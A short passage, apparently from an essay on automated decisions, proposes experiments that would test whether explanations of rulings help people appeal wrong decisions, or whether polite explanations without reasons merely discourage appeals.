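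An explanation that served people well would reduce appeals against correct rulings and increase appeals against wrong ones. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a ruling based on a false fact, such as a missed payment when their own records show they paid, and checking whether the explanation made them more likely to appeal. They could also test a polite explanation that gives no reasons. If people respond mainly to feeling respected, it might discourage appeals almost as well as a real explanation, much as the diet app's empty explanations won people's trust.
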